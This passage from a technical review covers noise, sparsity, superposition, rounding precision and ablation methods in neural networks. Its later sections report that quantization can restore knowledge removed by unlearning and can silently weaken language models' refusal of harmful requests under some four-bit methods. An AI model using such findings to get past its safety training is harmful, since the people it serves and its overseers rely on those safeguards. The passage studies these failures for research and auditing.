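The sensitivity penalty approximates the effect of small noise. Bricken and colleagues report that training with the penalty alone does not produce sparse activity, the main effect they found with real noise. They added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, or to lists of 256 numbers that another network had computed from the images, and trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units to reconstruct the clean versions. As the noise increased, fewer units were active on any one image.

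The explanation starts with the ReLU, which blocks noise as long as a unit's input stays below zero. The next table gives the error that noise causes in a unit's output for different distances between its noise-free input and the threshold. Distance and average shift are in standard deviations of the noise reaching the unit, and squared error is in units of that noise's variance.

| Noise-free input | Average squared error | Average upward shift in the output |
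|---|---|---|
| 2 below the threshold | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 1 below | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| At the threshold | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 above | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 2 above | 0.96 | 0.008 |

A unit well below its threshold transmits almost no noise, but an active unit transmits nearly all of it, so its activity has to improve the reconstruction more than the noise worsens it. Near the threshold, noise also raises the average output, because the ReLU cuts off the downward errors and keeps the upward ones. The best unit is therefore well below the threshold on most images and well above it on the few that contain its feature. Larger incoming weights don't help, because they amplify the input noise as much as the signal.

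Duplicating a unit doesn't help either, because two units with the same incoming weights receive identical noise, so their errors add up instead of canceling. In the averaging formula, this is the case where the noise correlation ρ is 1. Bricken and colleagues' derivation therefore predicts that units should specialize in different features, and they report that the trained units' activations had low covariance.

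Training with noise gave nearly all the units about the same negative bias, so each was off by default. Replacing the separate biases with a single shared one made almost no difference to performance or sparsity. The sparsity didn't come from dead units, which are never active on any image. When the network was trained on raw pixels, many units came to detect edges or small spots, like cells in the early visual system.

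The effect appeared in layers of 100 to 100,000 units, but it depended on the activation function. Units with a clear off state, such as ReLU units, became sparse, but sigmoid units, which can avoid noise by being either fully on or fully off, did not. Even with noise, plain gradient descent with a low learning rate and large batches could produce a network with about half its units active.

In a classification version of the experiment, the share of active units fell from 66 percent without noise to 55 and 45 percent at two low noise levels. After Bricken and colleagues gradually removed the noise, the networks trained at these two levels reached 94.3 percent validation accuracy, compared with 93.4 percent for the network trained without noise. But in AlexNet, an older and deeper image network, accuracy stayed about 20 points lower even after the noise was gone, and the apparent sparsity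 came from dead units.

### Sparse activity in transformers

Bricken and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with three blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer, to predict the next token in Wikipedia text. They added noise in front of every MLP layer for 200,000 steps, then turned it off. At a noise standard deviation of 3, the share of active units was much lower than in the model without noise:

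| MLP layer | Active units without noise | Active units after training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17% | 6% |
| Second | 18% | 2% |
| Third | 30% | 13% |

No units died, and the earlier noise significantly affected performance only at the highest level, a standard deviation of 8. So noise can change a language model's representations substantially without worsening its predictions. However, the models were small, and the experiment counted active units without testing whether any duplicated others.

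A sparse code can contain redundancy. *How Can We Be So Dense?* (Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019) shows that sparse representations can be more robust to noise and interference if the layer has enough dimensions. If each input activates 20 units, two random patterns share at least 10 active units about once in 1,500 tries in a layer of 100 units, but less than once in a trillion in a layer of 1,000. Half of an input's active units could therefore be enough to identify it in the larger layer, although no unit is a copy of another. In tests on handwritten digits and spoken commands, the paper's sparse networks were more robust than dense ones and had competitive accuracy.

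A layer in which 2 percent of units are active could still work without some of those units, or it could depend on all of them. Testing this requires removing units that are active on a given token, because removing inactive ones does little harm in either case.

Bricken and colleagues point out that more noise makes activity less sparse in associative memories, which retrieve stored patterns from damaged cues. These memories can retrieve the single nearest pattern from a clean cue, but with a noisy cue they average over many patterns and units to get an approximate answer. Transformer attention behaves similarly. The trend toward sparser activity under noise applies to units that can block noise with a threshold, and may not extend to the attention layers of the same model.

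### Features that share a unit by accident

Noise can also contribute to polysemantic units that neither save space nor protect information. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) studied such units in *Incidental polysemanticity*, first with an L1 penalty and then with noise. Their autoencoder has *n* features and at least as many hidden units, *m*, so every feature could have its own unit. Only one feature is on at a time. A feature's direction is a list of weights, one per hidden unit, that start at small random values.

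Two forces then act on each weight. Training increases it in proportion to its current size, because a longer direction makes the reconstruction better. The L1 penalty reduces every nonzero weight by the same amount. Ignoring constant factors, the weights grow if they are larger than

λ/(1 − length²)

and shrink if they are smaller, where λ here is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when the squared length of the direction is 0.9, and 0.2 when it is 0.95. As the direction gets closer to its full length of 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until only one is left. The winner is usually the unit that had the largest weight at the start.

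Two features have the same winner with probability 1/*m*. If their weights on that unit have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses its place there. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, so both features stay. This is the f₁ − f₂ code from the two-feature example, but in a layer that has room to keep the features apart. About half of the collisions end this way. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic units is about

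*n*²/(4*m*).

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units, and the number of polysemantic units followed this formula well. It predicts about 64 such units in the narrowest layer and four in the widest, which has 16 units for every feature. Removing accidental sharing by widening a layer therefore takes many extra units. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a shared unit, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights of each copy, and continuing training in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

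Lecomte and colleagues report in a later version of *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that noise in the units can produce the same effect as regularization. For this to happen, the noise has to make it better to represent a feature with one unit than with a mixture of units. Gaussian noise doesn't do so by itself, because reading one unit with a weight of 1 gives the same distribution of errors as reading four units with weights of 0.5. But if the noise in each unit is always +1 or −1, reading one unit always gives an error of size 1, while reading the mixture of four gives an error of size 2 in one case out of eight. If later layers can tolerate errors up to 1.5, the single unit is safer, even though the average squared error is the same. A nonlinearity in the hidden layer can also favor single units, as the ReLU does in the sparse autoencoder.

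One reader objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together. If two features sharing a unit were sometimes active at once, they would cancel, and training might separate them. The reader predicted that this would leave much less polysemanticity, possibly none. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that they should test how much this matters. The L1 penalty they used is also uncommon in practice, so the formula is a weak guide to how many shared units to expect in a language model.

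*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related but different reason for features to share dimensions. A model can save space by using the same dimensions for topics that rarely come up together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, sharing saves no space because other units are unused. Removing a shared unit from that model would remove two features, and the unused units would not back up either one.

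### How a variational autoencoder switches off weak variables

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has noise built into its compressed code. For each input, the encoder gives every latent variable, or position in the code, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The decoder receives a random value drawn from the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. For each latent variable, the training loss includes a cost of

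½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

The first term penalizes large means, which would otherwise let the encoder make the noise negligible, and the last term penalizes small noise. The penalty is zero only if μ = 0 and s = 1. If that holds for every input, the latent variable is pure noise, and the decoder learns to ignore it.

The linear case shows when this happens. Suppose the data are Gaussian, a component of the data has variance v, and the VAE reconstructs it with a remaining squared error D. If the loss counts squared error with a weight of 1/(2τ²), the best possible total cost of that component is

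D/(2τ²) + ½ ln(v/D).

The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty for the information. Their sum is smallest at D = τ². But D can't usefully exceed v, the error from ignoring the component completely, so any component with a variance below τ² is not encoded.

With τ² = 1, a component of variance 4 adds 2 to the loss if the VAE doesn't encode it, and 1.19 if the VAE uses a latent variable to reduce the error to 1. For a component of variance 0.8, reducing the error to 0.7 would lower the reconstruction term by 0.05 but raise the information term by 0.07, so the loss is lower if the latent variable carries only noise.

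The same penalty discourages copies of a latent variable. A single variable needs 1 bit to reduce the error from 4 to 1. If two variables each carry half of the necessary signal-to-noise ratio, each needs 0.66 bits, or 1.32 in total. One precise variable needs fewer bits than two noisy ones because the bits per variable grow only with the logarithm of its signal-to-noise ratio. Bricken and colleagues note that part of this penalty is closely related to the pressure against correlated units in their networks. The pressure toward sparse activity is missing because the latent variables of a VAE usually have no ReLU.

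A VAE thus removes weak components, as dropout does in a linear network, but stores the rest without copies.

### Noise chosen by an adversary

In adversarial training, an algorithm replaces random noise with a deliberate perturbation. At each step, it searches for the small change to the input that most increases the loss, and the network trains on the changed input. Averaging protects much less against these changes than against random noise. If an output is the average of *k* inputs, independent noise with standard deviation ε in each input changes the output by about ε/√*k*. An adversary who can move each input by ε can move them all in the same direction and change the output by ε. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the adversary's change is about 55 times as large.

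Robustness to random noise is poor evidence of robustness to an adversary. Bricken and colleagues do not claim that their sparse networks are adversarially robust. They cite an earlier sparse network that seemed to resist attacks only because the attack algorithm relied on misleading gradients, and other attacks still worked.

Superposition may make networks vulnerable because an adversary can exploit the interference between features. If so, adversarial training should reduce the number of features that share a layer. Bereska and colleagues tested this hypothesis using their count of effective features in networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training raised the count in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on task difficulty and network width.

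Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features when the networks distinguished only two classes. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60 percent, most of all in early layers. Networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image network, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, and the late layers ended up with as many as four times the number they had without adversarial training. The increase in the late layers disappeared when the researchers cut the network's width to a quarter.

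Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one without it keeps a smaller set of features. This explanation fits the main trends but not every result. Some networks gained features under mild attacks and lost them under stronger ones, and two-class networks sometimes had fewer features than three-class networks. The researchers didn't test whether the extra features caused the robustness.

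The number of effective features doesn't include copies, so the twofold increase doesn't mean that redundancy doubled. The added features might detect the same object in different ways, which would give the network backups for recognizing it. They might instead be defensive features that each rely on a single unit, which would not provide those backups.

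## Limited precision

Copies can protect a network against dropout and some kinds of noise. To reduce rounding error, storing each number with a few more bits usually takes fewer resources than adding copies.

### Rounding as noise

If the available levels are Δ apart, rounding to the nearest one changes a value by at most Δ/2. When the values range over many levels, all errors between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 are about equally likely, and the average squared error is Δ²/12. Rounding therefore resembles noise with that variance. One more bit doubles the number of levels, which halves Δ and divides the variance by four.

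Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded a language model's weights to between four and eight bits. The mean squared error was about 300 times smaller at eight bits than at four, close to the 4⁴ = 256 expected if each extra bit cuts the error by a factor of four. The factor is a little larger because the four-bit levels run from −7 to 7, which leaves one of the 16 available levels unused.

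### Bits or copies

Suppose four units hold the same value at four bits each and their rounding errors are independent. Averaging them divides the error variance by four, so together they are as accurate as one five-bit unit, but they use 16 bits instead of five. In general, *k* such copies gain ½ log₂ *k* bits of precision. Matching one eight-bit unit would take 256 four-bit copies.

Averaging exact copies of a unit does not reduce rounding error. If four copies hold the value 0.3 and round to whole numbers, all four give 0, and so does their average. Copies help if each adds a different offset before rounding, a technique audio engineers call dither. With offsets of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the four results are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Subtracting the average offset of 0.375 from their average of 0.75 gives 0.375, which is much closer to 0.3. Four units with evenly spaced offsets like these are equivalent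 to one unit with steps a quarter as wide.

| How the value is stored | Total bits | Error variance, relative to one four-bit unit |
|---|---|---|
| One four-bit unit | 4 | 1 |
| Four identical four-bit units | 16 | 1 |
| Four four-bit units with independent errors | 16 | 1/4 |
| Four four-bit units with evenly spaced offsets | 16 | 1/16 |
| One five-bit unit | 5 | 1/4 |
| One eight-bit unit | 8 | 1/256 |

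When both options are available, storing a value more precisely usually takes fewer resources than repeating it across units. However, added precision does not protect against dropout, which removes a unit together with all its bits.

Nerve cells may not be able to increase their individual precision as digital units can by using more bits. In Doi and Lewicki's model of the retina, each cell has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 (10 decibels), or about 1.7 bits. A digital unit with *b* bits has a ratio of 4ᵇ if its values are spread evenly over its range, so the cell is about as precise as a unit with three levels. Matching the precision of an eight-bit unit would take about 6,500 such cells with independent noise.

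### Where the noise approximation fails

The Δ²/12 rule assumes that the values cover many levels and stay within the range. With very few bits, the error depends strongly on the signal. If a weak feature never moves a unit more than Δ/2 from zero, every value rounds to zero and the feature disappears from that unit. Averaging could recover the feature if the error were random noise instead. The rule also fails when values outside the range are clipped. If the highest level is 7, a value of 70 becomes 7, an error far larger than Δ/2.

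Widening the range to fit the largest value prevents clipping but also widens every step. *S2D* (2026) points out that a single extreme activation can force nearly all the others into the same level. Suppose 64 activations share one four-bit scale, and one is 70 while the rest are about 1 in size. The step has to be 10, so the other 63 all round to zero.

A rotation can fix this by spreading the large value equally across the 64 units, so that each gets 70/8, or 8.75. The largest activation is then around 11 and the step about 1.6, so the error variance per unit falls from about 1 to about 0.2. Limited precision can therefore favor a distributed code, but that code isn't redundant, because recovering all 64 values still takes all 64 units.

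Floating-point formats use wider steps for larger values, so rounding errors grow with the signal. In linear networks, independent noise that grows with the signal favors spreading the signal evenly across units. Rounding should have the same effect only if the errors differ from unit to unit.

According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every transformer that researchers have examined has a handful of coordinates with activations hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These activations occur at a single token position and barely change from one input to the next. They influence where attention goes, and removing them can make the model worse, so the rest of the network doesn't seem to compensate fully for their loss.

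### Training with rounding in the loop

Post-training quantization rounds a model's values after training, while quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) explains that this simulation lets the model adapt to low precision. Only quantization-aware training can change which representation the network learns. Post-training quantization may erase a feature, but it can't lead the network to store that feature somewhere else.

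Rounding makes training difficult because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, described in *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), which computes the network's output with rounded values but calculates the gradient as if they had not been rounded. Training with noisy weights has an effect related to that of rounding. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) adds Gaussian noise of size δ to every weight, which keeps the network from relying on differences smaller than about δ.

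Low precision should leave less room for copies of the same information. Identifying one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits, which fit in a single four-bit unit but need at least four one-bit units. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022), Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues measure the average number of units needed to obtain a piece of information. This average is 1.67 when four one-bit units represent 16 classes, which leaves no spare capacity, and 1 when 16 units represent one class each.

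Ehrlich and colleagues trained small image classifiers whose activations had only two or three bits. The average number of units needed to read information about the class fell during training, ending close to 1 in the last hidden layers of their CIFAR-10 network. Most of this information could therefore be read from single units. But the average doesn't show whether the information was in one unit or copied across several. Their method works only for activations with a limited number of levels, so they couldn't compare these networks with full-precision ones. Gutknecht and colleagues also used low-precision activations, but compared dropout settings rather than levels of precision.

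As of late 2026, no published study appears to have measured how redundancy changes when otherwise identical networks train at different precisions. Pang, Cai and Zhang (2025), in *MEC-Quant*, argue that training with extremely few bits biases the learned representation, and add a training objective to counteract this. Their evidence is better performance on vision tasks, which doesn't show how many units hold each feature. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model trained with weights of about 1.58 bits each, enough for three values, and leaves open whether such models perform as well as full-precision ones at larger sizes.

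Studies of extreme activations give some indirect evidence. If rounding during training pushed networks strongly toward codes that spread activity evenly across units, these activations should fade in low-precision training. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, found that they persist. Early in four-bit training, the largest values drifted from unit to unit, but later they settled in a small, fixed set of "hot channels". In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, correcting the rounding errors in those channels and keeping a few sensitive operations at higher precision reduced the excess loss relative to 16-bit training from 0.94 percent to 0.58 percent.

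Other training choices can prevent the extreme values. *μnit Scaling* (2025) examined eight-bit models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. With the standard setup, the inputs to attention and MLP layers contained outliers at every size, but these inputs had none when the weights and activations were scaled differently. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that trained on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers because its developers replaced the standard optimizer. These choices matter for training stability as well as accuracy, since *TWEO* (2025) reports that activations above 1,000 make low-precision training overflow and collapse.

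### Units and features after rounding

Rounding could create duplicates in a trained model, because it can map slightly different values to the same level. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) tested this by counting pairs of MLP units whose activations had a correlation above 0.8 on a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Correlated pairs at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
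|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 907,352 | 748,867 | 781,583 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21,644 | 24,124 | 23,315 |

At four bits, the count fell by 14 percent in Phi-2 and rose by 8 percent in Llama-2-7B. The count changed more at eight bits than at four in both models, so the size of the rounding error alone can't explain the changes. The number of units that were almost always inactive stayed nearly the same.

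Singh and Sajjad also used attribution, which estimates how much each unit contributes to a prediction. They counted the units scoring above 80 percent of the highest score. Going from 16 bits to four raised the count from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2, from 1,280 to 1,393 in Llama-2-7B and from 4,693 to 4,942 in Qwen-3B. It lowered the count from 4,111 to 3,765 in Qwen-7B and from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. The threshold depends on the highest score, so the count can fall just because one unit's score rose.

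Duan looked at features instead of units. He applied the same sparse autoencoder to a model before and after rounding its weights, and counted a feature as surviving if its two sets of activations on the same text had a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Surviving features, Pythia-70M | Surviving features, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma-2-2B's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% | +2.6% |
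| 7 | 86% | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | +46.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At seven bits, Gemma's predictions improved even though nearly a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. The improvement may result from how the test was run, because the unrounded model's perplexity was 459, which is very high. It was still high, at 46, when Duan gave the model more context. The four-bit figures come from simple rounding, and methods that choose the rounded values more carefully may do less damage.

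Most of the lost features were only blurred. At six bits, no Gemma feature had a correlation below 0.5. Features with high peak activations were much more likely to survive. In Gemma at six bits, 92 percent of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5 percent in the bottom quarter. Deleting the smallest weights damaged mostly the same features. Linear networks trained with dropout also lose their weak components first, but their training gives the freed capacity to stronger components, which can't happen in a model that has already been trained.

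Low precision might do more harm to information that depends on several features at once than to information that depends on one. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models rounded to very few bits still write rare words they can no longer define. It proposes that individual features remain usable while combinations of them become unreliable, but this has not been tested.

### Unlearning and small weight changes

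Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly. If a weight moves by a tenth of the gap between rounding levels, it has a nine-in-ten chance of rounding to the same level as before. About one weight in ten moves a full level, so rounding preserves the average change across many weights but loses most individual changes. Wider gaps make this loss more likely. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) reports that exporting models with three-valued weights can undo most of the changes from training at a low learning rate.

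Machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular material, may depend on small changes of this kind. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that rounding the model can restore forgotten knowledge. Earlier attempts to recover such knowledge had been much less successful. In one case, a model retained 10 percent of the knowledge, and neither jailbreaks nor fine-tuning raised that to 20 percent. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of news articles, unlearned models typically kept about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54 percent after four-bit rounding.

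Rounding can't add the contents of a news article to a model, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning. Perhaps rounding reverses the small changes that suppressed it. The 2026 paper instead describes the problem as sharpness, meaning that forgetting works only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, and an error as large as the rounding error can move the weights out of that region. Random noise of the same size should also bring the knowledge back if sharpness is the cause, but not if rounding has to reverse specific changes.

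Newer methods reduce the problem but don't always eliminate it. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method after four-bit rounding and found that the score for remembered facts rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on news articles but fell from 30.9 to 25.5 on books.

### Refusal in quantized models

Early results on safety were mixed. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that moderate four-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves a model's trustworthiness. Later tests found much larger failures. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved.

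Seven of those nine cases came from the 11 models rounded with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular four-bit methods. By contrast, the four-bit format Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by less than three points in all six models tested.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded not a model's weights but the values it stores about earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell only from 65.3 to 65.0 percent at four bits, but it fell to 34.7 percent at two bits. The overall rate can stay nearly steady even when responses to many individual requests change. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6 to 33.4 percent at four bits, yet the model complied with 20 percent of the requests it had previously refused.

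Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether such shifts come from rounding itself or from any disturbance of the same size. In one test, each model was given the first eight tokens of a harmful reply to continue from. Four-bit rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful continuations from 18.0 to 24.2 percent. On jailbreak prompts, the rounding lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 45.0 to 34.8 percent. The rounded Llama model also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

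Kaya then replaced the rounding error in each weight matrix with another error of the same size, which was either the real error with its sign reversed, a shuffled version of the real error, or Gaussian noise. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Harmful continuations, Qwen2.5-3B | Compliance with jailbreaks, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real four-bit rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
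| Same error with the sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random errors, on average | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The effect also grew almost in proportion to the size of the rounding error. Even at half its real size, the error cut Llama's compliance by 5.8 points while hardly changing how well the model predicted text. Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific rounding error, not just its size.

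This doesn't show that rounding pushes refusal in a particular direction, since individual random errors moved Llama's compliance by anywhere from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The real rounding error seems to be of the same kind, but with an unusually strong effect. The noise approximation may describe the average over many possible roundings fairly well, but a quantized model uses only one. This would explain why audits get different results. With GPTQ, Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 points less often in Kadadekar's tests, while Kaya's version complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often, although the two used different prompts as well as different quantized copies.

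The damage doesn't show up clearly in the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that refusal largely depends on. In Kadadekar's quantized models, this direction's cosine similarity with the original was always above 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The units that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was also true of models that still refused. Kaya found that rounding moved activations along the refusal direction even in models whose behavior stayed the same.

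None of these experiments shows how many components refusal depends on. Rounding changes nearly every weight at once, including those in any backup copies, so it could stop a model from refusing some requests even if removing any single component would not.

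## What an ablation measures when information is stored more than once

Most ablations, unlike rounding, remove one component at a time and leave any copies of its information intact, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the component did nothing. The size of this error depends on how the network combines its components.

### Two components, three arrangements

Suppose components A and B together raise a network's output from 0 to 1. In an OR arrangement, either one is enough; in an AND arrangement, the network needs both; and in an additive arrangement, each contributes 0.5. The effect of an ablation is the drop in output it causes.

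| Arrangement | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Joint cost minus the two single costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The drops in performance from removing each component alone add up to the drop from removing both only in the additive case. In the OR case they add up to 0, so both components look useless. In the AND case they add up to 2, twice the largest possible drop. The interaction, shown in the last column, distinguishes the three cases, but computing it requires removing both components together.

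Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common way to give each component one fair score. A component's Shapley value is the average drop in performance when it is removed, taken over every possible order of removing the components one after another. In the OR case, removing A causes a drop of 0 if A goes first and 1 if B has already gone, so A's Shapley value is 0.5. In the AND case, the drop is 1 if A goes first and 0 if it goes second, which also averages to 0.5. In the additive case, the drop is 0.5 in either order. Both components therefore score 0.5 in all three arrangements.

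Shapley values detect OR pairs, which single ablations miss. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used them to rank the filters of the image network Inception-v3, where a filter is a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different places. Removing the 30 top-ranked filters effectively destroyed the network's accuracy. But a Shapley value of 0.5 doesn't show whether the network could spare the component. The performance drop from a single ablation is ambiguous too, because a drop of 1 fits both a component that performs the function alone and one that needs a partner.

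### Corrupting a clean run, restoring a corrupted one

Restoring a component's activation provides some of the information that ablating it misses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares two ways of copying activations between a clean prompt, which produces the behavior, and a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. Noising runs the clean prompt and overwrites a component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, to test whether the behavior needs that component. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and restores the component's clean value, to test whether that is enough to bring the behavior back.

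| Arrangement | Loss from corrupting A in a clean run | Gain from restoring A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A is unused | 0 | 0 |

Corrupting A doesn't change the output in the OR case because B still has the right value, and restoring A doesn't change it in the AND case because B still has the wrong one. With two components, A's Shapley value is the average of the effects of corrupting and restoring A, so it hides the difference between them, which is what distinguishes OR from AND.

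Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ran both tests on every attention head of several language models. Their main case is indirect object identification, a much-studied task. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. Wang and colleagues had earlier attributed this behavior in GPT-2 small to 26 of its 144 heads. Three of these, the name movers, write the correct name to the output. Another eight, the backup name movers, have a larger effect when the name movers are removed. The usual measure of performance is the margin, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one.

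Restoring one of the name movers on its own raised the margin by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting the same head lowered the margin by only 0.29 and ranked twelfth. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by restoring but between 15th and 128th by corrupting. Restoring can also understate a head's importance. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by corrupting, but only one did by restoring, because their signal is useful only in combination with heads that are still corrupted.

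The two rankings nearly agree when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar. Their rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differ in one word. On the name task it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small with entirely new names, and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Swapping the names, a milder corruption, raised the correlation in GPT-2 small to 0.92, but it hid four heads that the stronger corruption had revealed, one of which had ranked second.

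Restoring can also miss a backup that contributes little until other components are removed, because it copies the backup's value from the clean run, where those components are intact. Restoring one such backup head alone raised performance by about 0.12, and corrupting it lowered performance by 0.05. With the name movers ablated, corrupting the same head lowered performance by 0.31.

With more than two components, each one can also be tested with some of the others intact and the rest corrupted. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a component helps, its gain, in every possible combination of the others, and reports three numbers. The unique part is the smallest gain in any combination. The redundant part is the gain when the component is alone minus that smallest gain. The synergistic part is the largest gain minus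 the gain when alone. For A, these are 0, 1 and 0 in the OR case; 0, 0 and 1 in the AND case; and 0.5, 0 and 0 in the additive case.

They also prove that pairwise scores can fail when three components work together. If the answer is the parity of three bits, some widely used scores give every pair 0 and others give every pair 1/4 or −1/4, although no pair alone determines anything about the answer.

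Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in the name task. Two of these heads had almost no effect alone (−0.05 and −0.02) but had synergistic parts of 0.59 and 0.46. Testing every subset of all 26 heads would require 67 million tests.

### What goes in the component's place

An ablation must also replace the component's output with something, and the choice of replacement can change the result completely. For example, suppose two units are exact copies that output 1 for French text and 0 for English, and half the texts are French. The table shows the average squared error after replacing one unit's output, for three ways a later layer might read the pair.

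| The later layer reports French if | Zero | Mean (0.5) | Value from a random text | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either unit is 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| both units are 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (it reports the average of the two) | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The two nonlinear readers here are a sum capped at 1 and a ReLU of the sum minus 1. Zero ablation makes the same pair of copies look like an OR in the capped-sum row and an AND in the ReLU row, because the later layer reads a zero as "English". The remaining unit still holds the answer in both cases, and the later layer can read it without error if the ablated unit is set to 0 for the capped sum or 1 for the ReLU. Replacing both units with constants gives an error of at least 0.25, whatever the constants, because neither unit then depends on the text.

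The last column is optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes it as the standard and distinguishes two ways an ablation does damage. Deletion removes information that the network needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat one input as another, or may conflict with the other components' outputs and produce activations that never occurred in training. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component encoded about the current input, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

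For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the name task, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, at least two-thirds of the damage measured with the other three methods was a side effect of the replacement. Backups cause the opposite error, so a study that uses zero ablation can miss a component that has a backup and greatly exaggerate the role of one that doesn't.

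Researchers have disagreed about which replacement values are least disruptive. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and means both take the model too far from activations that could really occur, which favors values resampled from another input. But Li and Janson found that for the median component, a resampled value did more excess damage than the mean, which suggests that resampling isn't enough to avoid the problem.

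Mean ablation also has problems, because a fixed replacement removes a different amount of signal from each prompt (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*). Suppose a unit is at 5.0 for a true statement and 5.2 for its false counterpart, and its dataset mean is 4.5. Replacing 5.0 with 4.5 moves the unit further from the "false" value, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to delete. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three other popular interventions also push activations outside their natural distribution, even when the model's behavior looks right.

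Optimal ablation takes more computation because it starts from the mean and adjusts the replacement value by gradient descent, for up to 1,000 steps in the benchmark *MIB* (2025). It also doesn't solve the problem of backups, since the measured effect of ablating one of two copies can be exactly zero. The result depends on the inputs used to find the replacement value.

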